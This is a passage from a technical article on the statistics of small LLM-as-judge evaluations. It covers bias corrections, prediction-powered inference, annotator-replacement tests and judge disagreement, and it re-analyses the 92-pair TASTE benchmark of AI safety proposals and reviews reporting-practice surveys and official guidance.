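One of those studies reported 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59, and Li and colleagues attribute the gap to one category dominating. Rearranging the kappa formula gives a chance agreement of (0.80 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59) = 0.51. If the ratings had two categories, they were split almost evenly and neither dominated. If they had five, one must have been much more common than the rest. Checking the explanation would require the full table of ratings.

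Comparisons between evaluators are even harder to check. The Williams test needs the correlation between the two evaluators, which a paper may not report. With correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 on 40 items, p could be 0.14 or 0.0007 depending on that missing correlation. A 40-row file with the human mark and each evaluator's mark would let anyone calculate it, look for odd items, regroup related ones or try another coefficient. The file would not show how many other prompts the developer had tried before choosing the one whose marks it contains.

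## Experiments combining a few human labels with many machine scores

A team with 40 human-labelled outputs can usually have an LLM judge score thousands more at little cost. So far the labels have served to test the judge, but they can also correct its scores, which lets the team estimate how good the system that produced the outputs is.

Suppose evaluator A is the judge. As in the kappa example, the 40 gold labels are split evenly between pass and fail, and A wrongly passes five outputs and wrongly fails five. A then scores 1,000 unlabelled outputs and passes 60% of them. The team wants to know what share of these 1,000 outputs people would accept.

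### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Two rates describe the judge's mistakes. Its sensitivity, *q*<sub>1</sub>, is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, and its specificity, *q*<sub>0</sub>, is the share of unacceptable outputs that it rejects. For A, both are 15 out of 20, or 75%. If the true share of acceptable outputs is *θ*, the judge passes a share

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

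because it passes some unacceptable outputs by mistake. Solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For A this is (0.60 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.70, so the corrected estimate is 70%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine it with an interval that counts the uncertainty from both samples. With *n* machine-scored outputs, *m*<sub>0</sub> labelled unacceptable ones and *m*<sub>1</sub> labelled acceptable ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

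$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

In the example, the three terms of the numerator are 0.0002, 0.0008 and 0.0046. The 1,000 unlabelled outputs contribute only the first, about 4% of the total, so having A score a million more would barely reduce the standard error of 15 points.

To compute the interval, Lee and colleagues add one right and one wrong verdict to each group of labelled items, much as Bonett and Price add imaginary items, and shift the centre slightly. A's interval then runs from 43% to 100%. The textbook interval for the raw pass rate is much narrower, at 57% to 63%, but doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

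Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that scored 1,000 outputs, and used 200 human labels for the correction. The corrected interval contained the true share about 95% of the time for each of the 21 true shares tested. The raw interval almost never did, except at a few values where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out. This is good evidence that the method works with 200 labels, five times as many as the team in the example has.

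### When the judge is near chance

The denominator, *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1, is the gap between the judge's pass rates for acceptable and unacceptable outputs. If A passes 55% of acceptable outputs and 45% of unacceptable ones, the gap is 0.1, and a one-point change in the observed pass rate changes the estimate by ten points. If a judge performs at chance, the gap is zero, so its pass rate carries no information about quality.

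The table assumes that 70% of outputs are truly acceptable, the judge scores 1,000 outputs, and people have labelled 20 acceptable and 20 unacceptable ones. The last column shows the estimates if the judge passes one more or one fewer of the 20 acceptable labelled outputs.

| Judge's accuracy on each kind | Gap in pass rates | Standard error (points) | Estimate after one verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
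| 90% | 0.8 | 6.7 | 66% or 75% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 15.1 | 64% or 78% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 42 | 56% or 93% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 86 | 47% or 140% |

If the team ignored the judge and labelled 40 randomly chosen outputs, the standard error would be 7.2 points, so only the 90% judge is worth using here. Lee and colleagues show that, for large samples, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of output must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to beat using the same labels directly on the outputs. Even a 90% judge helps only if the true share lies between about 17% and 83%.

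### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a different correction in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It works for marks as well as verdicts, and it needs the labelled items to be a random sample of the outputs under evaluation:

1. Have the judge score every output, labelled or not.
2. Average the judge's scores over the unlabelled outputs.
3. On each labelled item, subtract the judge's score from the human one, and average these gaps.
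4. Add the two averages.

In the example, A's mistakes cancel, so the average gap is zero and the estimate stays at 60%. If A had passed 24 of the 40 labelled items while people accepted 20, the average gap would be −10 points and the estimate would be 50%.

The estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is, because step 3 measures the same bias that enters at step 2. A poor judge still adds noise. The human-minus-judge gaps are +1 on five items, −1 on five and 0 on 30, so their variance is 0.25. The human labels alone have the same variance, so adding A's 1,000 scores does not make the estimate more precise.

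A later version, PPI++, therefore puts a weight *λ* on the judge's scores:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar f_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here *ȳ* is the average human label and *f̄* is the judge's average score on each set. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is close to the covariance between human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. For A, this is 0.125/0.25 = 0.5. People accepted 50% of the labelled items, while A passed 50% of the labelled items and 60% of the rest, so the estimate is 50 + 0.5 × (60 − 50) = 55%. The standard error falls from 7.9 points with labels alone to 6.9.

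The same counts give 70% by one method and 55% by the other. Lee and colleagues' correction uses the labelled items only to measure the judge's error rates, and ignores that people accepted half of them. That is sensible if the team deliberately collected 20 acceptable and 20 unacceptable outputs. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the prediction-powered estimate was biased whenever the share of acceptable outputs differed between the labelled set and the test set, while their correction stayed unbiased.

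Their method requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets. Hand-picked failures may be more blatant than ordinary ones, which would make the judge look better at catching failures than it is. If the team samples the labelled items at random, both methods are valid, and prediction-powered inference is more precise here, with a standard error of 7 points instead of 15.

### How many labels the scores are worth

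The gain depends on *ρ*, the correlation between human and judge scores. With *n* human labels among *N* scored items, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \dfrac{n}{N}\right)}$$

With 30 human labels, 300 scored items and a squared correlation of 0.4 between the labels and the judge's scores, the effective sample size is 30 / (1 − 0.4 × (1 − 30/300)) = 30/0.64, or about 47. The judge's scores add the equivalent of about 17 labels and narrow the confidence interval by 20%.

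| Squared correlation | Effective labels, 300 scored items | Effective labels, unlimited scored items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 37 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 47 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 65 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 107 | 150 |

Adding more machine scores soon stops helping. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* shows that matching the precision of *n*\* human labels alone takes at least *n*\*(1 − *ρ*²) human labels, however many items the judge scores, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. At a squared correlation of 0.4, matching 100 labels takes at least 60. Evaluator A's squared correlation is only 0.25, so adding its 1,000 scores to 40 human labels gives about the same precision as 53 human labels alone.

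Applications often use more labels than that. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) extended the method to search engines, using 100 human-labelled queries and 10,000 unlabelled ones.

### Significance tests on raw judge scores

Many researchers skip the correction. They check a judge against a few human labels, report high agreement, and then run significance tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo simulated this practice by comparing equally good systems using judges with various biases and amounts of noise. For marks from 1 to 5, the false-positive rate was highest when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, the range usually called "almost perfect". It returned to 5% only above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, the false-positive rate fell as Cohen's kappa rose, but it could still be 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

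This is probably because noise in a judge's scores makes its bias harder to detect. Suppose a judge gives one system's answers 0.15 points too much because they are longer. If the item-by-item differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error over 200 items is 0.11, and the bias will usually be too small to reach significance. With a more consistent judge, whose differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.04. The same bias is then 3.5 standard errors from zero, so it will nearly always be significant and look like a real difference between the systems.

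Arawjo built prediction-powered versions of nine standard tests, including the paired t-test and Wilcoxon's. In about 3.7 million simulated comparisons with no true difference, their false-positive rates stayed close to 5%. The rates rose when the labelled items were not a random sample.

A test on real essays gave the same result. Trained raters had marked 860 essays by learners of English on four topics, and their marks did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the marks of six LLM judges, whose weighted kappa with the raters was 0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic. The topics differed significantly in a test on the judges' marks (p = 0.0002) but not in the corrected test (p = 0.31). The corrected test found a difference in 5% of 300 random choices of the labelled essays.

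Analysing only the 30 labelled essays per topic also avoids the false finding, but the correction increases power by about 9 percentage points on average in simulations with three systems. Arawjo considers a judge worth using if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and not worth using if it is below 0.2.

The correction, like any test of a fitted evaluator, needs labels that the developer didn't use for tuning. If the judge matches people on all 30 labelled items, every gap is zero and the method treats the judge as never wrong, although a judge that is wrong on 5% of outputs would match all 30 about a fifth of the time. To avoid this, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items on which the judge errs slightly, once in each direction.

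### When the correction does worse than labels alone

In very large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone. With a few dozen labels it can be less precise, because it estimates the weight it gives the machine scores from those same labels.

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, tested PPI++ on more than 50,000 language model answers that people had marked as refusals or not. They estimated the refusal rate from small labelled samples combined with 1,000 unlabelled answers, and repeated this 350 times. Compared with using the labels alone, PPI++ cut the error by about 30% for some models and increased it by as much as 20% for others.

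They trace the failures to judges whose scores hardly vary. The weight's denominator is the variance of the judge's scores, so when that variance is small, any error in the covariance becomes a large error in the weight. If a judge flags 5% of answers as refusals, 20 labelled items contain one flagged answer on average, and the weight depends heavily on whether a person agreed with that flag.

In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the exact loss from estimating the weight. For normally distributed scores and unlimited unlabelled items, PPI++ beats *n* labels alone only if the correlation between judge and people exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.16 for 40, which most usable judges would pass. Real data can require more labels than the formula predicts. On a set of protein predictions with a correlation of 0.81, the formula gives a break-even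 point of four labels, but the method needed about ten.

The confidence intervals are a more serious problem. The usual variance estimate treats the weight as known, and Mani and colleagues prove that this estimate can never exceed the one from labels alone. Even a judge that guesses at random therefore makes the interval narrower. With 20 labels on the protein data, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

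Their remedy is cross-fitting. The researcher estimates the weight on one half of the labels, applies it to the other half, swaps the halves and averages the two results. This makes the estimate unbiased, and on the protein data it raised coverage to the level of labels alone. But each weight comes from half as many labels, so the required correlation rises to 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), or 0.35 for 20 labels.

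Eyre and Madras instead shrink the weight towards zero by adding a constant to its denominator, as ridge regression does. In a case where PPI++ did 20% worse than labels alone, this did about 10% better. They choose the constant by cross-validation on the labelled items, which is unreliable with so few. Arawjo also shrinks the weight, by an amount that depends on how uncertain it is. Arawjo applies the 15-item minimum in evalstats to the human labels for each system, but advises collecting at least 30. Shrinking the weight reduces power by a few points when the judge is very good.

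For evaluator A, whose correlation with people is 0.5, all this matters less than how small the gain is. By the formula of Mani and colleagues, estimating the weight reduces the effective sample size from 53 to about 51, or to 49 with cross-fitting. With 16 labels instead of 40, A would add the equivalent of one to three labels. A team that already has a weight from an earlier study of the same judge can avoid this loss by reusing it, since the estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen without looking at the current labels.

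### The Alternative Annotator Test

Some teams want a judge to replace human annotators altogether. The test that Calderon and colleagues devised for this decision works like this:

1. Set one annotator aside. On each item, measure how well the judge agrees with the remaining annotators, and how well the annotator set aside agrees with them.
2. Compute the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
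3. Test whether the judge's share is greater than the annotator's share minus a tolerance, *ε*. With 30 or more items this is a one-sided paired t-test, and with fewer it is a Wilcoxon test.
4. Repeat for every annotator, and correct the p-values for multiple comparisons.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The tolerance *ε* allows for the judge's lower cost. With *ε* set to 0.2, a judge can pass even if its share is somewhat lower than the annotator's, as long as the evidence rules out a shortfall of 20 percentage points or more.

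Suppose the judge does strictly better than an annotator on 6 of 40 items, strictly worse on 8, and ties on 26. The judge then does at least as well as the annotator on 80% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 85%. With a tolerance *ε* of 0.2, the test gives p = 0.06, and the judge doesn't win. With the same proportions on 100 items, p = 0.007, and the judge wins. With a tolerance of 0.1, p would be 0.20 on 100 items, and the judge would not win. Because *ε* can decide the result, a team should fix it before seeing the data.

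With the minimum of three annotators and 50 items, the test takes 150 human labels. A team that only wants to know how good a system is would learn more by labeling 150 different outputs once each. The repeated labels are useful for the replacement decision because they show how much people disagree.

Passing is also easier when the annotators are inconsistent, since the judge then has less to match.

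### Disagreement between judges

All of these methods concern one named judge. A claim about LLM judges in general also has to allow for the disagreement between judges that Anand measured. When *n*<sub>i</sub> items and *n*<sub>j</sub> judges score a set of systems, the error variance of a system's average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_{r}^2}{n_i n_j}$$

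The first term arises because some items suit some systems, the second because some judges favour some systems, and the third covers everything else. The second term does not contain the number of items, so adding items cannot reduce it.

Anand expresses the consequence as a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, one judge drawn from a panel of nine had a reliability of 0.46 with 30 items, and adding more items could not raise it above 0.60. Reaching the conventional standard of 0.8 with 30 items would take 25 judges.

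Removing a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a near-duplicate raised the ceiling on MT-Bench to 0.80, and five judges were enough. In a separate comparison, replacing a generic scoring guide with the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. A better scoring guide costs nothing per call, so it is worth trying before adding judges.

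Asking judges which of two answers is better, instead of asking for a mark, raised the ceiling to 0.99, which nearly removed it. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind was 7.0 points, so a researcher who shows the answers in only one order could mistake this bias for progress. Even with the answers shown in both orders, the smallest difference that one judge could reliably detect on 30 items was 19 points.

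Anand also found that 99.8% of repeated calls initially returned a stored copy of the first answer, because the service between the researcher and the models was caching responses. Anyone who reruns a judge to measure its consistency should check for caching, which makes every judge look perfectly consistent.

Arawjo's six judges shared a bias on the essay topics, and adding judges does not remove a bias that they all share. Human labels can reveal it, but only if they cover every system in the comparison. In a paired design, people have to label each system's output on the same items, so with two systems, 40 labels cover 20 items.

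## A benchmark of 92 pairs examined: TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can judge proposals for research on AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Each item is a pair of proposals, and the gold label is the one that an experienced researcher preferred. Random guessing would score 50% on average. The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%. With only 92 pairs, it is unclear how much of the spread between models is due to chance.

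### How the pairs were built

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, generated the proposals. The team first gave it 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme and used it to generate questions that could have motivated them. They kept 45 questions, including some they had written themselves, and used the model to produce three new proposals for each.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the 135 proposals, and four of them rated each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time researcher) and reported their confidence. The four raters then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

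A pair entered the benchmark if one researcher had scored both proposals with strong confidence after discussion and the two scores differed by at least two points. This produced 166 pairs, but four proposals appeared in 21, 21, 36 and 40 of them. Baig and colleagues therefore capped each proposal at ten pairs, which left 92 pairs over 50 proposals. The two proposals answer different questions in 74 of these pairs and the same question in 18. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 gold labels, and that researcher and two others together supplied 79.

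### The human estimate

To estimate how well a person would do, Baig and colleagues compared each gold label with scores from the two raters who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller. When a pair's proposals came from different questions, often no other researcher had scored both, so the team drew one score at random for each proposal and checked which was higher. Seven pairs produced only ties. On the other 85, the drawn scores agreed with the gold label 77.4% of the time.

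The standard error of that figure is 4.5 points, which gives an interval of about 69% to 86%. The figure also depends on which pairs the cap removed, and it ranged from 70% to 82% when the team removed them at random instead of by a fixed rule. In a summary of the work, Baig and colleagues give a more conventional measure of 83%, but it uses only the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

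The filters raised agreement, though the evidence for each is thin. Among strong-confidence judgments, agreement with the other raters was 59% before discussion (70 comparisons) and 68% afterwards (58 comparisons). The standard error of that 9-point gap is about 8.5 points, so the discussions may not have helped much. If the team chose the filters after seeing such figures, the 77% would be somewhat too high, because filters tend to look better on the data used to choose them.

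### What 19 guessing models would score

At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error on 92 independent pairs is √(0.25/92), or 5.2 points, so 95% of random guessers would score between about 40% and 60%. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had the highest score at 60%, which is 55 pairs right, or 55½ with half credit for a tie. A random guesser would get at least 55 right about 4% of the time, and the two-sided p-value is 0.08.

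That calculation suits a model chosen before the test, but Fable 5 was singled out because it came first among 19. The highest of 19 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.84 standard deviations above the mean. If 19 models were all guessing on TASTE, the best would score about 50 + 1.84 × 5.2 = 59.6% on average. The chance that at least one of them would get 55 or more pairs right is about 52%.

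The rest of the scores look like guesswork too:

| | Observed on TASTE | Expected from 19 independent guessers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 60% | 59.6% |
| Lowest score | 41% | 40.4% |
| Average score | 51.8% | 50% |
| Standard deviation between models | 5.1 points | 5.2 points |

After a correction for 19 tests, a single model would need 61 pairs right, or 66%, to differ significantly from chance.

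Real models are not independent, because they learn from similar text and probably prefer many of the same proposals. If the scores of any two guessing models had a correlation of 0.5, each score would still have a standard error of 5.2 points, but the scores would tend to be high or low together. The spread between them would shrink to 3.7 points, and the best score would average 56.8% instead of 59.6%. At least one model would reach 55 pairs about 28% of the time.

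The observed spread of 5.1 points would then be larger than guessing explains, which would suggest that some models really agree with the researchers more than others. Deciding between these explanations requires each model's verdict on each pair. Safety researchers can check this, because Baig and colleagues share the benchmark with them on request.

Each model judged every pair four times, in both orders and both with and without the motivating question, and Baig and colleagues averaged the four probabilities into one verdict. Reversing the order changed some models' probabilities by as much as 25 points. Averaging removes much of that noise from a model's verdict, but it doesn't narrow the range of scores expected from guessing, because a guesser's averaged verdict is still right half the time. Treating the four answers as separate items would give 368 verdicts and a standard error of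 2.6 points, which would wrongly put Fable 5 almost four standard errors above chance.

### Pairs that share a proposal

The 5.2-point figure is calculated as if the 92 pairs were independent. But the pairs reuse 50 proposals, so a model that rates one proposal unusually high or low can get several pairs right or wrong at once.

A model that gives each proposal a random mark and always prefers the higher one illustrates how large this effect can be. If two pairs share a proposal that the gold labels favour both times, the model gets both right when the shared proposal has the highest of the three marks, which happens one time in three. Two independent guesses would both be right one time in four. The correlation between the model's scores on the two pairs is therefore (1/3 − 1/4)/(1/4), or 1/3.

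If the shared proposal should win one pair and lose the other, the correlation is −1/3. This case is uncommon here because the scores in a pair differ by at least two points on a five-point scale, so within one researcher's scores, only a proposal with a 3 can win one pair and lose another.

On average, each pair shares a proposal with at least 7.3 others. The four most-used proposals account for more than half of this overlap. If *r* is the average correlation between two pairs that share a proposal, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + 7.3*r*, a version of the design effect.

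| Correlation between pairs that share a proposal | Effective number of pairs | Standard error at chance (points) | 95% band for a guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 5.2 | 40% to 60% |
| 0.1 | 53 | 6.9 | 37% to 63% |
| 0.2 | 37 | 8.2 | 34% to 66% |
| 1/3 | 27 | 9.7 | 31% to 69% |

Models compare two proposals directly and don't always do so consistently, so the true correlation is probably below 1/3.

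A bootstrap can also account for the reuse of proposals. The usual version draws 92 pairs with replacement and gives Fable 5 a standard error of 5.1 points. The alternative draws 50 proposals with replacement and weights each pair by the number of times one of its proposals was drawn multiplied by the number of times the other was. A pair drops out if either of its proposals isn't drawn, so a typical draw includes only about 40% of the pairs.

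This second bootstrap, which resamples proposals, gives Fable 5 a standard error of about 9 points if the scores are independent and more if they are positively correlated. Its interval is at least as wide as 42% to 77%, compared with 50% to 70% from resampling pairs. Resampling proposals overstates the uncertainty because it counts the noise in each pair about three times, while resampling pairs ignores the dependence between pairs. The right width is between the two. A researcher with the individual verdicts could estimate it by adding the covariances between pairs that share a proposal.

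The published scores already suggest that the four most-used proposals affect the results. Baig and colleagues also scored the models on the 52 pairs that contain none of these proposals. The 19 models averaged about 44% on those pairs, which implies about 62% on the other 40. Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 56% on the full set but 40% on the 52 pairs.

The gap between people and Fable 5 also shrinks, from 17 points on the full set to 8 on the 52 pairs, where the human estimate is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. The 8-point gap has a standard error of roughly 9 points. Researchers probably still agree with the gold labels more often than most models do, but the evidence that they beat Fable 5 depends heavily on pairs involving four proposals.

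### The smaller comparisons

Baig and colleagues also used TASTE to study what helps or hinders the models. They warn that the small number of pairs and their limited independence restrict what they can learn from such tests, and that ten researchers from two organisations may not represent the field. They add that intervals of roughly ±10 points make it hard to compare models.

Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest, a gain of 11 pairs. An exact test on the pairs whose verdicts changed between the two settings gives a p-value of about 0.02 if they make up 20% of the benchmark, 0.05 if they make up 30% and 0.10 if they make up 40%.

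Fable 5 was also the only model to improve clearly in a second format, in which models scored one proposal at a time. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. That makes a fluke in one set of answers less likely, but the second test used the same 92 pairs. Sixteen models ran at two or more effort settings. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, at least one would show a gain significant at the 5% level about a third of the time. That Fable 5 improves with effort is a reasonable hypothesis to test on new pairs.

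Another test put researchers' past ratings into the prompt to see whether models could learn their preferences. To keep these examples separate from the test pairs, Baig and colleagues split the 45 questions three times, each time taking examples from 30 questions and testing on the other 15. If the three test sets had not overlapped, only about a third of the pairs that span two questions would have had both questions in the same set. The team therefore chose test sets that sometimes overlap but together cover every pair, and scored each pair under the first split that covered it. No model saw ratings of the proposals it was judging, but the formulas for ordinary cross-validation don't apply directly because they assume equal folds with no overlap.

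Adding examples to the researchers' scoring guide changed the 19 models' scores by −10 to +12 points, and by +3 on average. If 30% of verdicts changed, the standard error of each difference would be 5.7 points, and only a change of more than 11 points would be significant. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra exceeded that, and about one model in 19 would do so by chance. The scores therefore don't show that examples help some models and not others. The models' written explanations, which often relied on crude rules such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like, are better evidence on this point.

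When the question was removed from the prompt, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answer the same question. For one model, that is a net gain of three pairs, too few for a p-value below 0.25. Averaging the five models reduces the standard error only if they improve on different pairs. With 30% of verdicts changing, the standard error of the average gain is about 6 points if the models' changes are unrelated and 13 if all five change on the same pairs, so the gain is between 1.3 and 3 standard errors.

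Other evidence supports this finding. Of the 19 models, 16 did better with the question hidden and two did worse. When the question was visible, 42% of the explanations for these pairs rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it, which the scoring guide had told raters to ignore. The figure was 5% for pairs from different questions. Showing the question fairly clearly changes how the models judge, but the size of the effect on accuracy is much less certain because it comes from 18 pairs.

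Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that span two questions when it could see the questions, and Baig and colleagues take this as a sign that future models could match people. Taken alone, 51 correct out of 74 gives a p-value of about 0.002. But this is the highest of 38 scores, from 19 models with the questions shown or hidden, and correcting for that raises p to about 0.06. Accounting for reused proposals would raise it further. The score is still the best evidence in the paper that any model has real skill at the task.

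Across the 19 models, the more a model's answers changed when the proposals switched places, the lower it tended to score, with a correlation of −0.46. Fisher's interval runs from −0.76 to −0.01, and the models are not 19 independent data points because several come from the same company.

### The November rerun

Sarah Wang (2026) ran TASTE on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

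Random guessing gives a score under 50% about half the time. For a score below 50% to differ significantly from chance on 92 independent pairs, a model has to get 36 or fewer right (39%). Among 20 independent guessers, at least one would score that low about 38% of the time. If pairs that share a proposal have a correlation of 0.2, a single guesser would score that low about 10% of the time.

A model can also score below chance because it detects a quality that matters to the researchers but prefers proposals with less of it. Baig and colleagues asked five models to rate which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their importance ratings, which hardly predicted the gold labels. Their novelty ratings did predict the labels, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, but were only weakly related to their preferences. For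 one model, Anthropic's Opus 5, that relationship was slightly negative. A model with a stronger preference for the less novel proposal could score well below 50%.

If such a reversal were real, choosing the proposal a model rejected would make a useful judge and turn a score of 37% into 63%. But a developer who reverses the verdicts after seeing the score has fitted the evaluator to these 92 pairs, so only new gold labels could show that the reversed judge works. The rerun also does not show that newer models have become worse at judging research, because most models' scores on TASTE are compatible with no skill and the benchmark could not detect a small true improvement or decline.

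### How far the example carries

TASTE can identify a strong evaluator. A model with a true accuracy of 77% would almost certainly score significantly above chance on 92 independent pairs. A model with a true accuracy of 65% would do so about 83% of the time, and one with 60% less than half the time. These probabilities apply to any benchmark with 92 independent yes-or-no items, but the effective sample sizes in the table above apply only to TASTE. A benchmark that used 184 different proposals for its 92 pairs would avoid the dependence caused by reusing proposals, but experts would have to read almost four times as many.

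Small benchmarks also differ in what each item measures. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested 20 models on eight open-ended tasks that involve designing a series of experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Models were scored on how efficiently they used computing power compared with a human expert. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Eight tasks were enough to exclude equality with the experts because the estimated advantage was large, but the interval is still wide, and the best of 20 models probably had some luck. This result doesn't contradict the low scores on TASTE, because a model could be good at running experiments without sharing researchers' preferences between proposals.

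## Surveys of reporting practice and the advice that follows

Baig and colleagues warned readers of TASTE that intervals of roughly ±10 points make models hard to compare. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### What the surveys counted

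Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then chose the final 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

Forty-six randomly chosen papers also received a second review. Agreement averaged 0.524 on a variant of kappa that treats every answer as equally likely by chance. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean two reviewers disagreed on 24% of papers, more than the 16% that used statistics. Reviewers probably agreed more often on whether a paper has error bars than on whether it defines "reasoning" clearly, but the decimal place in 16.0% still suggests too much precision.

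The 16% figure counts any uncertainty estimate, so a bootstrap interval on 15 items, which is usually too narrow, counts the same as a Wilson interval. It also covers benchmarks of every size, and a missing interval matters far less on 10,000 independent questions than on 40. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, cautions that the figure doesn't mean all the reported differences are noise. A survey of papers can't show what researchers calculated but left out, or how many of their conclusions an interval would have changed. The survey behind the figure also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

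The same review found that 17.1% of benchmarks chose at least some of their items at random, and only 7.0% chose all of them at random. The usual intervals and tests assume a random sample, so reporting them more often would not fix the lack of random sampling.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined 22 studies that evaluated AI in hiring. Of 28 reports of results, 21 (75%) gave only a point estimate. Four always included some measure of variability, and only one of those used confidence intervals. The Wilson interval for the 75% is 57% to 87%, and it would be wider if reports from the same study resemble each other.

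Some methods hardly appear in the literature. Arawjo searched the full text of the ACM's library of computing papers for "prediction-powered inference" and got 10 results. These are papers that mention the method, and the number that use it correctly may be higher or lower.

### What the official advice asks for

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, 2026) announces a draft guide, AI 800-2, and invites comments until 31 March. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft asks testers to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims beyond what the benchmark covers. The choice between confidence intervals and standard errors matters on a small set because a perfect score has an estimated standard error of zero.

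According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft distinguishes variation in a model's answers from variation in the choice of test items, and suggests reporting item-level results as well as totals. The Princeton researchers want testers to run every task several times and report how much the results vary on each. Of two systems with the same accuracy, one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails different ones each time. Five runs of an LLM judge on 40 items would show inexpensively how much its results vary on each item, but would do little to narrow the confidence interval.

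The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, proposes confidence intervals for "almost all evaluations". In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, giving a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for its accuracy. The page doesn't name the method, but the numbers match Wilson's interval rather than the textbook normal approximation, which would give 76% to 90%.

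The page then compares this model with one that scores 87 and concludes that there may be no reason to prefer either because their intervals overlap. That is correct for these scores, but overlap is a poor general test when both models answer the same questions. For example, scores of 80 and 90 out of 100 have overlapping Wilson intervals of 71% to 87% and 83% to 94%, but if the higher-scoring model wins 11 of the 12 questions that only one model answers correctly, the exact paired test gives p = 0.006.

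*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a joint guide from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the European Union and Japan. It recommends checking automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, and recording each change to the test procedure with the reason for it and its effect on the results. It does not cover how to interpret results.

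Arawjo complains that official guidance tells people to compute 95% intervals without recommending methods for small samples or LLM judges. A separate NIST report names generalized linear mixed models as a method, but they need far more data than two evaluators on 40 items provide.

Arawjo's own checklist is for studies that combine human and machine judges, and it is much more specific. It asks researchers to report:

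- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings
- how they sampled the items for human labelling
- how they built and validated the judge, and how they kept that data separate from the study data
- who the human raters were, how far they agreed and how the researchers combined their ratings
- the squared correlation between the judge and the raters
- the correction they applied, its result and the effective sample size

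In Arawjo's essay example, the squared correlation is 0.42, so the 30 human ratings per topic are equivalent to about 47. The checklist is designed for teams that use a judge to measure something else. A team comparing judges also needs to report the paired table and the number of prompts it tried, which aren't explicitly on the checklist.

### A reporting list for 20 to 100 items

A team with a set of this size can report everything that matters in half a page and one small file:

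1. The raw counts, such as 30 of 40, and not just 75%. For right-or-wrong scores, the counts are the full distribution, which *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* considers more informative than an interval.
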